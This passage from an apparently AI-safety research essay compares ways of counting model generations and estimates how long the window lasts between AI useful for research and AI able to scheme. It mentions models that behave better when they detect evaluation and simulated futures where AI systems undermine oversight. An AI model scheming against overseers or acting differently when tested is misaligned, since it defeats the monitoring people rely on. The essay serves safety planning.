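For many models, pretraining is the most expensive step, and a developer can build several finished models on one base. Counting base models should therefore filter out names that mark only a new round of reinforcement learning. The three Sonnets have the same loss to three decimal places, so Anthropic probably built them all on one base, and under this definition they would count as one generation. GPT-4o and o1 also appear to share a base, and o3's loss is only 0.002 lower.

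The finished models differ a lot, though. The Sonnets gained 10.5 AECI points with no change in loss, and OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that second gain to reinforcement learning. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining gives a model its knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it to a task. Loss measures only the knowledge gained in pretraining.

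GPT-4.5 was a new and larger base model with clearly lower loss than o3, so a count of base models puts it a generation ahead. But it scored 137 to o3's 149, because OpenAI had not trained it to reason at length before answering. Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. Later training can raise capabilities well above that lower bound.

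Outsiders also struggle to tell when a developer has switched to a new base. Anthropic has not said which Claude models share one. A LessWrong comment, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, suggests that everything from Opus 4 to Opus 4.8 had a common base, based on prices and the chips Anthropic had at the time. If the guess is right, Anthropic released half a dozen versions of Opus, and its models improved greatly, without a new generation in this sense.

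Published losses are only partial evidence of whether two models share a base. Two models with the same loss can have different bases. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, but GPT-5.2, which came out between them, had a much higher one, so OpenAI can hardly have kept a single base throughout. A small difference in loss is also ambiguous. Fable 5.1's loss is 0.002 below Fable 5's, which might mean that Anthropic trained a new base or just trained the old one for a bit longer.

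### Training compute

In the early years of large language models, compute clearly separated the generations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts each step between GPT models at roughly a factor of 100. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so counting generations by compute would make GPT-5 a step backwards.

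The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, had stopped working as a marker even earlier. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Erdil estimates from the speed and price of later models that GPT-4o had only about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. The estimates are rough, and Erdil warns that the GPT-4o figure could easily be off by a factor of two, but the models clearly got smaller. Once millions of people were using the models, it made sense to train smaller ones on more data because smaller models cost less to run. Companies could also use a large model to teach a small one.

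Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 strengthen the case against using compute to define a generation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that many of them used considerably less, and notes that McCandlish clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning. So a company can train several leading models in a year without any of them reaching 10^26 operations, a tenth of what GPT-5 would have used on the old trend.

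The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov reads the statement as consistent with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 being above 10^26, and guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Greenblatt's earlier estimate of around 10^27 for Mythos Preview. McCandlish says outsiders have generally guessed too high. Developers usually keep the real figures secret for competitive reasons, so nobody outside Anthropic can say whether Fable 5.2 took twice or twenty times as much compute as its predecessors.

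Compute would be a bad way to count model generations even if the figures were perfect, because it leaves out better algorithms. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports McCandlish's view that a large part of the recent gains came from algorithms, not just from more compute. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in one training run.

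Compute still matters. Epoch AI analyst Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Kaplan, developers need huge amounts of compute for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. This spending pays for the discoveries that make each run cheaper, so a company's total budget can grow very fast while the size of its individual runs hardly changes.

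Some researchers try to rescue the measure by switching to effective compute, which gives credit for better algorithms:

effective compute = C × A

C is the compute a developer used, and A is how many times more compute the same result would have taken with the algorithms of a reference year. If a new method lets a developer reach a given loss with a quarter of the compute, A is 4.

A, the gain in training efficiency from better algorithms, depends on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each word, might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25. On a logarithmic scale, the same invention would count as almost none of a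 tenfold step at the smaller size and more than half of one at the larger. Two careful people could therefore count different numbers of generations from the same records if they measured efficiency at different run sizes.

### Steps on a capability index

An index measures what the finished model can do, regardless of where the ability came from. A single benchmark can't do this for long. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, but GPT-4.1, in 2025, scored only 90.2%. The newsletter Understanding AI says around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. MMLU therefore can't separate any of the models that matter for the window.

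Ho and colleagues get around this by fitting many benchmarks together, using the S-shaped formula described earlier. Their data contain 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs have a score. This is enough as long as the benchmarks overlap. If models X and Y have no benchmark in common, but each shares one with model Z, the fit can still place X and Y relative to each other. To keep these links strong, Ho and colleagues drop any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

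The computer starts every model and benchmark at zero, then adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary because the predictions stay the same if you add 5 to every capability and difficulty, or double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, the common-sense test WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 then comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of about 83% and 93%. The public ECI uses the same method but rescales the numbers to make them easier to read.

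The mathematics doesn't determine how large a fixed step on such a scale should be. Ho and colleagues suggest defining it as the gap between two familiar models and measuring progress in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". One jump is 1.05 units on their scale, and o1-mini was about half a jump better than GPT-4. They also find that capability on their scale predicts fairly well how long a task a model can do, measured by how long the task takes a person, which gives the step some meaning outside the index. By their formula, one jump multiplies that length by about 48, so if one model can handle ten-minute tasks, a model one jump better can handle eight-hour tasks.

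Anthropic's version, AECI, works the same way but uses different tests. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with only a few links to Epoch AI's public data. The older models offer a partial check on whether the private tests could favour Anthropic's view of what matters, because Ho and colleagues also scored those models, mostly on public benchmarks. Both indexes put GPT-4o lowest, then GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, with similar relative distances between them. The indexes share some data, so they aren't fully independent, but their agreement makes it unlikely that GPT-4.5's poor showing against o3 is a quirk of Anthropic's tests.

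AECI is least reliable at the top, where the newest models are. Most of its benchmarks were already too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, which made that model's score less certain. The public index has the same problem. In the data for Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4, which is nearly seven points wide, and GPT-5 is only four points below it. The scales differ, so that interval can't be applied to AECI, but the two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 is probably too small to count as a step of any kind.

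A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted at working out where a photograph was taken. More worryingly, GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability rose sharply while its index score stayed flat. A model could move towards either threshold without the index changing much if the relevant skill has little weight in the index.

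### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.2

Counting the same stretch of progress under each definition is the easiest way to see how much the definitions have diverged. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Fable 5.2 in the autumn of 2026, about two and a third years later.

Fable 5.2 is two generations after Claude 3 if only whole version numbers count (Claude 4 and Claude 5). Counting every new version number, regardless of model size, gives at least twelve generations: 3.6, 3.7, 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.5.

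There are probably three to five new base models at the frontier. 机器之心 puts the fall in Anthropic's loss between mid-2024 and mid-2025 at roughly 0.012, so there was at least one new base by then, presumably the one behind Opus 4. Mythos Preview and Fable 5, which share a loss of 0.250, add a second. Fable 5.1 may add another. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 have different losses, so they are two more, or one if you count each batch once. The total would be higher if Opus 4 to 4.8 did not share a base.

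Counting generations by compute requires a guess about how much Anthropic used. If it used ten times as much for Fable 5.2 as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a generation is a factor of 100, as it was for the early GPT models, the two are half a generation apart. Effective compute also includes algorithmic efficiency, which Ho and colleagues estimate grew about sixfold each year. Over two and a third years that is a factor of about 65, so effective compute would have grown about 650-fold, or 1.4 generations. If efficiency had grown only threefold a year, the result would be just over 1 generation. Ho and colleagues derive their estimate partly from their capability index, so effective compute is not really independent of the fourth method.

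Fable 5.2 is 49.4 AECI points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is 4.7 times the gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05 units in Ho and colleagues' data, which use a different scale. GPT-4o and o3 appear on both scales and are 0.74 units and 22 AECI points apart, so 1.05 units would be about 31 AECI points. By this rough conversion, Fable 5.2's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 1.6 times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

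| Definition | Generations |
|---|---|
| Whole version numbers | 2 |
| Every new version number | at least 12 |
| New base models | 3 to 5, possibly more |
| Training compute, steps of 100 times | 0.5, if compute grew tenfold |
| Effective compute, steps of 100 times | 1.4, on the same guess |
| AECI, steps of 10.5 points | 4.7 |
| AECI, GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps | 1.6 |

The highest count is more than twenty times the lowest. Some of this spread comes from the choice of unit, since halving the unit doubles the count. But the definitions also differ on where the progress happened, which changing the unit cannot fix. Between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the index rose by a fifth of the total distance while the base stayed the same. Across the last four Claude models in the first table, the smallest drop in loss, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, came with the largest gain in AECI, and the largest drop came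 with the smallest gain. With so few models and such small differences, this could be noise, but it provides no evidence that loss and capability improve together.

### Choosing a definition

The index is the best of the four for measuring the capability gap. A developer needs to know how much of the distance between the two levels of ability the next model will cover, regardless of whether the gain comes from pretraining or reinforcement learning. The step should be the typical gain from one frontier model to the next in the same series, because that determines whether a model can jump over the whole gap. Developers would still need benchmarks for research and for stealth, for the reason GPT-6 Astra's hacking scores illustrate.

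Base models are more informative about hidden reasoning, because the ability to work without a chain of thought rises as pretraining loss falls. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, so they should be similar in this ability despite the 22-point gap between them. A new base model with much lower loss would be a warning sign even if the finished model's benchmark scores had barely moved. Loss is a better measure than a count of base models, since it is public for some models and the count is mostly guesswork.

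Evaluators should count finished models as generations, because two models with the same base can behave differently. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and that a mistake in the rewards of even one can make a model's bad behaviour worse. Some recent alignment incidents involved faulty environments of this kind. Evaluators can therefore learn little about the aims of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from a test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

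Results also don't carry over from one model to another within a batch. In Anthropic's automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. Kaplan takes this as early evidence that stronger base models learn more from alignment training. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved better partly because it could tell it was being tested. Either way, these are four systems to examine, though they belong to one generation by most of the other definitions. Version names are a usable list of such systems as long as readers don't infer anything from the version numbers, but the list leaves out models that a company uses only internally.

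Training compute is a poor measure of the window. A plan to pause after every hundredfold increase in compute might not have triggered a single pause between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Fable 5.2. Compute is more useful for estimating who could build a leading model. If leading models take fewer than 10^26 operations to train, more companies can afford to train one than the old trend suggested, provided that they have the algorithms.

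## Converting a capability gap into models and months

The capability gap, D, is expressed in index points, but a safety plan needs it in models or months. Dividing D by the average gain from one model to the next gives the number of models in the window, and dividing it by the rate of progress per month gives the window's length in months. Nobody has measured D, so every result depends on an assumed value of D.

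The earliest candidates for the two thresholds give a rough estimate of the gap, D. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 was the first useful model and Claude Mythos 5 the first that could scheme, and that Mythos 5 is about as capable as Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's ECI scores are 150.0 for Opus 4.5, 155.0 for Opus 4.6, 157.7 for Opus 4.8 and 162.5 for Fable 5. The usefulness threshold would then lie between 150.0 and 155.0 and the scheming threshold between 157.7 and 162.5, so D would be between 2.7 and 12.5 points.

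Other candidates give different gaps. If no model can scheme yet, D has no known upper limit, and if AI became useful only with Opus 5.5, D might be negative. The scores are also imprecise. The 90% intervals for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 overlap, so a gap of 2.7 points is hard to distinguish from zero. The gaps of 3 and 12 points used below are only examples of a small gap and a large one.

### How many models land in the gap

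Suppose each new model in a developer's series scores g points more than the last. The last model below the usefulness threshold misses it by some distance x, between 0 and g. Nobody set the threshold with these models in mind, so assume that every value of x is equally likely. The next model lands g − x points above the usefulness threshold, which puts it inside the gap if g − x is less than D. If D is smaller than g, the chance of this is D/g. If D is at least as large as g, some model always lands in the gap. So

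P(at least one model in the gap) = min(1, D/g)

Expected number of models in the gap = D/g

If successive models are 5 points apart and the gap is 3 points wide, there is a 60% chance that one model lands in the gap and a 40% chance that none does. If the gap is 12 points wide, there is a 60% chance that two models land in it and a 40% chance that three do, so the expected number is 2.4.

Five points is a realistic step for Anthropic's unreleased models. 机器之心 lists three such models from Kaplan's charts, with AECI scores of 175.8 in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November, so the steps were 6.0 and 4.5 points. The steps between released models, from Fable 5 through Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, were smaller, at 4.7, 2.8 and 2.0 points.

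Uneven steps make it more likely that a developer skips the gap. A large step covers more of the scale than a small one, so a threshold is more likely to fall inside a large step. The Opus models show how much this matters. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, the ECI steps were about 5.0, 1.0, 1.8 and 3.9 points, an average of 2.9. By the simple formula, a 3-point gap could not fall between two of these models. But suppose the usefulness threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on this stretch of 11.6 points. If it falls in the 5-point step, the next model is within 3 points of it only if the threshold is in the top 3 points of that step. The same is true of the 3.9-point step. Only 8.75 of the 11.6 points are favourable, so the chance that a model lands in the gap is 75%, not 100%. (These steps are about as large as the errors in the scores, so the percentage is only an illustration.)

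The steps are smaller across the whole industry because several companies set records. In Epoch AI's data, the record rose from 136.6 to 162.5 in twelve steps between o1-mini and Fable 5, an average of 2.2 points each. The same calculation gives an 88% chance that a record-setting model from some company lands in a 3-point gap. This offers limited reassurance, because a company can test a rival's public model but can't inspect how the rival trained it, and the scheming threshold depends on each company's own oversight.

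Two models in the gap also provide less evidence than two independent experiments if the second inherits much from the first. The nonprofit research group EleutherAI has built a mathematical model of whether humans keep control of AI development, and it assumes that a major release replaces about half of what shapes an AI model's behaviour in training. If so, tests of one AI model are partly informative about the next.

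### Crossing both thresholds in one training run

A model overshoots if it jumps from below the usefulness threshold to above the scheming threshold in a single step. With steps of 5 points and a gap of 3, the chance of overshooting is 40%.

Overshoot also makes the average window length misleading. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, a 3-point gap takes 2.6 months to cross. But if each new model is 5 points above the last, models arrive 4.3 months apart. There is a 60% chance that a model lands in the gap, which gives a window of 4.3 months. Otherwise there is no window. The average is 2.6 months (60% of 4.3), but no window can have that length. A plan that needs two months would work 60% of the time and have no time at all in the other 40%.

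Developers could reduce this risk by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. If capability rises evenly during a run, testing at m evenly spaced points cuts the effective step from g to g/m. With steps of 5 points, testing halfway through each run and at the end would put at least one test inside a 3-point gap.

Anthropic seems to have checkpoints less than two AECI points apart. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws the AECI graph from METR's assessment of Anthropic and notes that two of the unreleased models on it share dates with public models. dprkay takes each pair to be two checkpoints built on the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is about three weeks of progress at the 29 points a year of METR's trend line. With steps that small, a 3-point gap would contain one or two checkpoints.

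A model is harder to test in the middle of pretraining because it hasn't yet learned to carry out tasks. Developers can measure its loss at that stage, and Kaplan says that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning will add. To find out whether a half-trained model could scheme, a developer would first have to put a copy through reinforcement learning, which takes time and money.

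Finding a checkpoint in the gap doesn't lengthen the window by itself. If the run continues, the checkpoint is out of date within weeks, and evaluators gain one more model to study. The benefit is larger if the developer stops the run and uses the checkpoint. It would then have a useful model that cannot scheme, for as long as it is willing to delay training a better one.

### Rates on the public index

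Epoch AI gets its figure of 14 points a year by fitting a straight line to the reasoning models that set records, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Fable 5 in June 2026. A separate line through the best non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year. The endpoints alone give similar rates. From o1-mini to Fable 5, the record rose 25.8 points in 21 months, or 14.9 a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the non-reasoning record rose 11.4 points in just under two years, or 5.8 a year.

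An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a rate of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after it. It used data going back to December 2021 and looked for a bend in a single line through all the record-setting models, instead of sorting the models into two types. The two analyses give somewhat different figures for the old rate but nearly the same figure for the recent rate, which is what matters for the window.

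A steady recent rate is only one possible reading of the data. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted later models, then added an observation and repeated the process. The main test was how well the curves predicted the next six months.

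Epoch AI did this with the data prepared in four ways, because the choice of models can create an apparent acceleration:

- Record on release: only models that beat every earlier model.
- Named releases: the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- Daily maximum: the best score available on each day, which stays flat until a better model appears.
- Daily interpolation: the same, but with a straight line drawn from each record to the next, so that more frequent releases don't by themselves look like faster progress.

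On three of the four measures of capability, progress had sped up since 2023, and the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. On a straight line, a 12-point gap takes 10.3 months to cross whenever the window opens, but on an upward-bending curve it takes less time the later the window opens.

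The fourth measure, built from the machine learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Deceiving an overseer is a different kind of task, and if training improves it more slowly than it improves coding, models are approaching the scheming threshold more slowly than 14 points a year.

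One company's rate can also differ from the industry's. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of notes that has grown since 2024, points out that the 2024 speedup was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled. On this view, each company sped up once, at different times, and Anthropic's later acceleration may just reflect the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning rather than help from AI research assistants. METR instead guesses that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Anthropic's current rate should hold steady for a while if nostalgebraist is right, but keep climbing as the assistants improve if METR is right.

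### Why loss sped up and the index did not

The decline in OpenAI's pretraining loss has accelerated much more sharply than any capability index. Cotra and Denain date the acceleration to February 2026 and find that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since then. Their fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model. Other ways of drawing the trend lines give multiples from four to ten.

The ECI shows no such jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 in December 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 in July 2026. That gain of 7.8 points in seven months equals 13.5 points a year, almost exactly the industry's long-run trend, while OpenAI's loss was falling sharply.

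Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that three METR researchers published on 5 December about why OpenAI's loss and capability scores have moved differently. A model's benchmark score depends both on how good its base model is and on how well it uses a long answer, for example to plan, check and correct itself. Both the ECI and METR's own capability index let models write at length. OpenAI could therefore have raised its scores before 2026 mainly by teaching models to use more words, and since then mainly by improving the base models. The index would then rise steadily throughout, while loss would stay flat and then drop. The researchers published the hypothesis in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports, but it fits the jump in scores from GPT-4o to o3 at almost the same loss.

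*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues for a more mundane explanation of the sharp bend in loss itself, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw does not claim to be sure of this account, but considers it the default explanation. If it is right, the recent rate includes a backlog of delayed progress and won't last. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761, an average of 0.057 a year. That is 2.6 times the old rate, but little more than a third of the new one.

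Anthropic's loss curve gives some support to gw's account. It also steepened in 2026, but less clearly. METR thinks the change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. By November its best internal model had reached 0.225, or about 0.043 a year. Anthropic's loss has therefore been falling about twice as fast as before, rather than seven times as fast.

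The choice between these rates matters most if the scheming threshold depends on unwritten reasoning, which improves as loss falls. Suppose the loss of OpenAI's models had to fall by another 0.03 to reach that threshold. That would take 16 months at the old rate of 0.022 a year, about 6 months at the average rate since GPT-4o, and about 10 weeks at the 2026 rate of 0.156 a year. The ECI could rise at the same steady pace in all three cases, so a developer tracking only the ECI would not see that the window was closing early.

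### Anthropic's rate in 2026

Anthropic has published AECI scores for both released and unreleased models, and the two sets give different rates of improvement. The score rose from 169.9 for Fable 5, released in June, to 177.4 for Opus 5.5, released in September, a gain of 7.5 points, or about 2.1 a month. The unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, or about 3.5 a month.

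The dates are too imprecise to give the monthly rates to two significant digits. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Opus 5.5 in late September, so the rate between those two is 2.0 to 2.2 points a month. Extending the series to Fable 5.2, which scored 179.4, adds uncertainty because sources disagree about its release date. 机器之心 puts it in September, which would make the rate about 3 points a month. Anthropic's own announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, is from November, which would make the rate about 1.9. The rate for unreleased models is also uncertain, because Kaplan's charts give only the month for each. If the first dates from 1 August and the last from 30 November, the rate is 2.6 points a month. If they date from 31 August and 1 November, it is 5.2.

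The figure of 3.5 may also be too high because of where the series starts. The August model's loss was 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's, so it may have been a version of Fable 5.2 that Anthropic had not finished training. Measuring from an unfinished model to the best model of November would exaggerate the pace.

Other evidence suggests a pace of about 3 points a month or slightly more. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, notes that the jump from Fable 5.2 to the November model is about as large as the one from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, which took only about two months. A commenter there calculates that at that pace an Opus model would have reached about 185 by mid-November, so the score of 186.3 is on trend. dprkay's line through the Opus models alone rises 34.8 points a year, or 2.9 a month. dprkay doubts this can last, because the larger Mythos models are improving only 27 to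 29 points a year and the Opus line would soon overtake theirs. Opus may be catching up temporarily by learning from Mythos.

The estimated rate of Anthropic's progress also depends on whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump. If it was, counting it as part of the slope overstates how fast the next models will improve. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. According to Mowshowitz, a jump with no later acceleration no longer fits once the unreleased models are included. Adding those models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

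dprkay also suspects that capability indexes may be prone to straight lines. People write new benchmarks in response to what models can already do, and developers train models in response to the benchmarks. An index built from such tests might rise smoothly even if the underlying abilities came in bursts.

### The same gap at different rates

| Rate | Points a month | Gap of 3 points | Gap of 12 points |
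|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, non-reasoning models | 0.5 | 6 months | 24 months |
| ECI, reasoning models | 1.2 | 2.6 months | 10.3 months |
| AECI, Anthropic's released models (Fable 5 to Opus 5.5) | 2.1 | 1.4 months | 5.7 months |
| AECI, METR's trend line for Anthropic | 2.4 | 1.2 months | 5.0 months |
| AECI, Anthropic's unreleased models | 3.5 | 0.9 months | 3.4 months |

Part of the difference between the ECI and AECI rows arises because the two indexes use different scales. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, the ECI rose by 20.7 points and the AECI by 29.4, so one ECI point corresponded to about 1.4 AECI points. The ratio is about 1.2 when measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. A gap of 12 ECI points would therefore be about 15 to 17 AECI points. Anthropic would cross that gap in 7 to 8 months if it improved at the rate of its released models, or in 4 to 5 months at the rate of its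 unreleased ones.

After this correction, Anthropic's released models are improving about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as the public trend, and its unreleased models more than twice as fast. The unreleased rate is more useful for a developer's own planning, because the window closes once a model past the scheming threshold exists, even if the public can't use it. But that rate is based on only three models.

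The non-reasoning rate is now mostly of historical interest. It would apply again only if developers lost the gains from reinforcement learning, and the recent data show no sign of that.

### When useful models speed up research

All these lengths assume that the rate stays constant, but the window opens when AI begins to speed up research substantially. Suppose progress starts at r points a month and the rate doubles every T months. Adding up the progress until it equals D gives

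W = T × log₂(1 + 0.69 × W₀ / T)

where W₀ = D/r is the length at a constant rate and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. A doubling every 12 months would be in line with the change that METR found at Anthropic over the past year. With that value of T, a window of 10.3 months shrinks to 8.1 months.

EleutherAI's model offers another way to do this calculation. It treats AI and human labour as interchangeable and defines parity as the point where AI labour doubles the speed of AI development, which is roughly the usefulness threshold if "substantially" means a doubling. EleutherAI extrapolates that AI labour would grow from parity to ten times human labour in about 1.4 years, doubling every five months. Human labour stays fixed at 1 unit, so total labour grows from 2 units at parity to 3 after five months and 5 after ten. If capability rises in proportion to total labour, the window lengths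 for a 12-point gap are as follows.

| Starting rate | Constant rate | Rate doubles every year | AI labour doubles every five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, reasoning models | 10.3 months | 8.1 months | 7.5 months |
| AECI, Anthropic's released models | 5.7 months | 4.9 months | 4.7 months |
| AECI, Anthropic's unreleased models | 3.4 months | 3.1 months | 3.1 months |

Acceleration shortens the longest window by more than two months but the shortest by only about ten days, because a short window ends before the rate rises much. For a plan that relies on a three-month window, an error in D or in the starting rate matters far more than whether progress is exponential. The top row probably still overstates the window, because most of the models behind Epoch AI's trend came out before AI was much help to researchers.

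EleutherAI's own results cover a similar span, although they concern AI systems' behavior rather than their capabilities. In the median simulated future where control fails, AI systems that undermine oversight are doing a fifth of AI's development work about 1.4 years after parity. In the fastest failures, this takes five months. EleutherAI says it is too uncertain about several inputs for these runs to identify a likely future.

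Useful models can also improve monitoring, which raises the scheming threshold. If the gap is D points, models improve by r points a month and better oversight raises the threshold by s points a month, the window lasts D/(r − s) months. With a gap of 12 AECI points and models that improve by 2 points a month, the window lasts 6 months if the threshold stays fixed and 8 months if oversight raises it by half a point a month. If AI assistance doubles both rates, the 8 months shrink to 4, but if it doubles only the oversight rate, they grow to 12. Nobody has measured s, but the length of the window depends on how much of the first useful models' research goes to oversight rather than capabilities.

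If AI makes all research twice as fast, the window lasts half as many months but has room for the same amount of research, and the expected number of models in the gap, D/g, does not change. But some work cannot speed up this way, such as having people read transcripts, bringing in outside evaluators or agreeing on what to do about a bad result. If each model is 5 points above the last, evaluators would have 4.3 months with each model at Epoch AI's rate, but about six weeks at the rate of Anthropic's unreleased models.

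## Release intervals from 2023 to 2026

In 2026 OpenAI has released a new flagship model about every eight weeks, and Anthropic about every six. These intervals are roughly how long evaluators have with a model before its successor arrives. Headlines often give much shorter intervals, sometimes only a few days, because they count releases by the whole industry. Other headlines say that a model stays the best available for about seven weeks, which is the time until some company, possibly the same one, releases a model that is better by any margin.

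### Main releases since GPT-4

The table below includes a launch if the company presented the model as its best general model so far or gave a new version number to one of its largest models. It leaves out smaller models (such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6.1 Terra), "pro" versions that give an existing model more time to think, and models available only to selected customers (such as Claude Mythos Preview). Google's series starts with Gemini.

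| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 Mar), GPT-4 Turbo (6 Nov) | Claude 1 (14 Mar), Claude 2 (11 Jul), Claude 2.1 (21 Nov) | Gemini 1.0 (6 Dec) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), o1-preview (12 Sep), o1 (5 Dec) | Claude 3 (4 Mar), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 Jun), Claude 3.6 Sonnet (22 Oct) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 Feb), Gemini 2.0 Flash (11 Dec) |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 (27 Feb), o3 (16 Apr), GPT-5 (7 Aug), GPT-5.1 (12 Nov), GPT-5.2 (11 Dec) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 Feb), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 Aug), Sonnet 4.5 (29 Sep), Opus 4.5 (24 Nov) | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 Feb), Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 Mar), Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov) |
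| 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 (23 Apr), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 Jul), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Opus 5 (24 Jul), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (late Sep), Fable 5.2 (Nov) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 4 (by Nov) |

Most of the recent dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The dates for OpenAI's latest launches come from a copy of its notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Epoch AI's dates for some models differ by up to twelve days. For example, it dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, the date in the model's version name, although Anthropic announced the model on 4 March.

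The next table gives the median number of days between launches. Each interval is counted in the year it ended, and the last column counts launches on the same day as one.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 237 (one interval) | 126 | none | 67 |
| 2024 | 122 | 108 | 186 | 42 |
| 2025 | 84 | 75 | 56 | 22 |
| 2026 | 56 | 41 to 44 | 93 (one interval) | 15 (to 3 September) |

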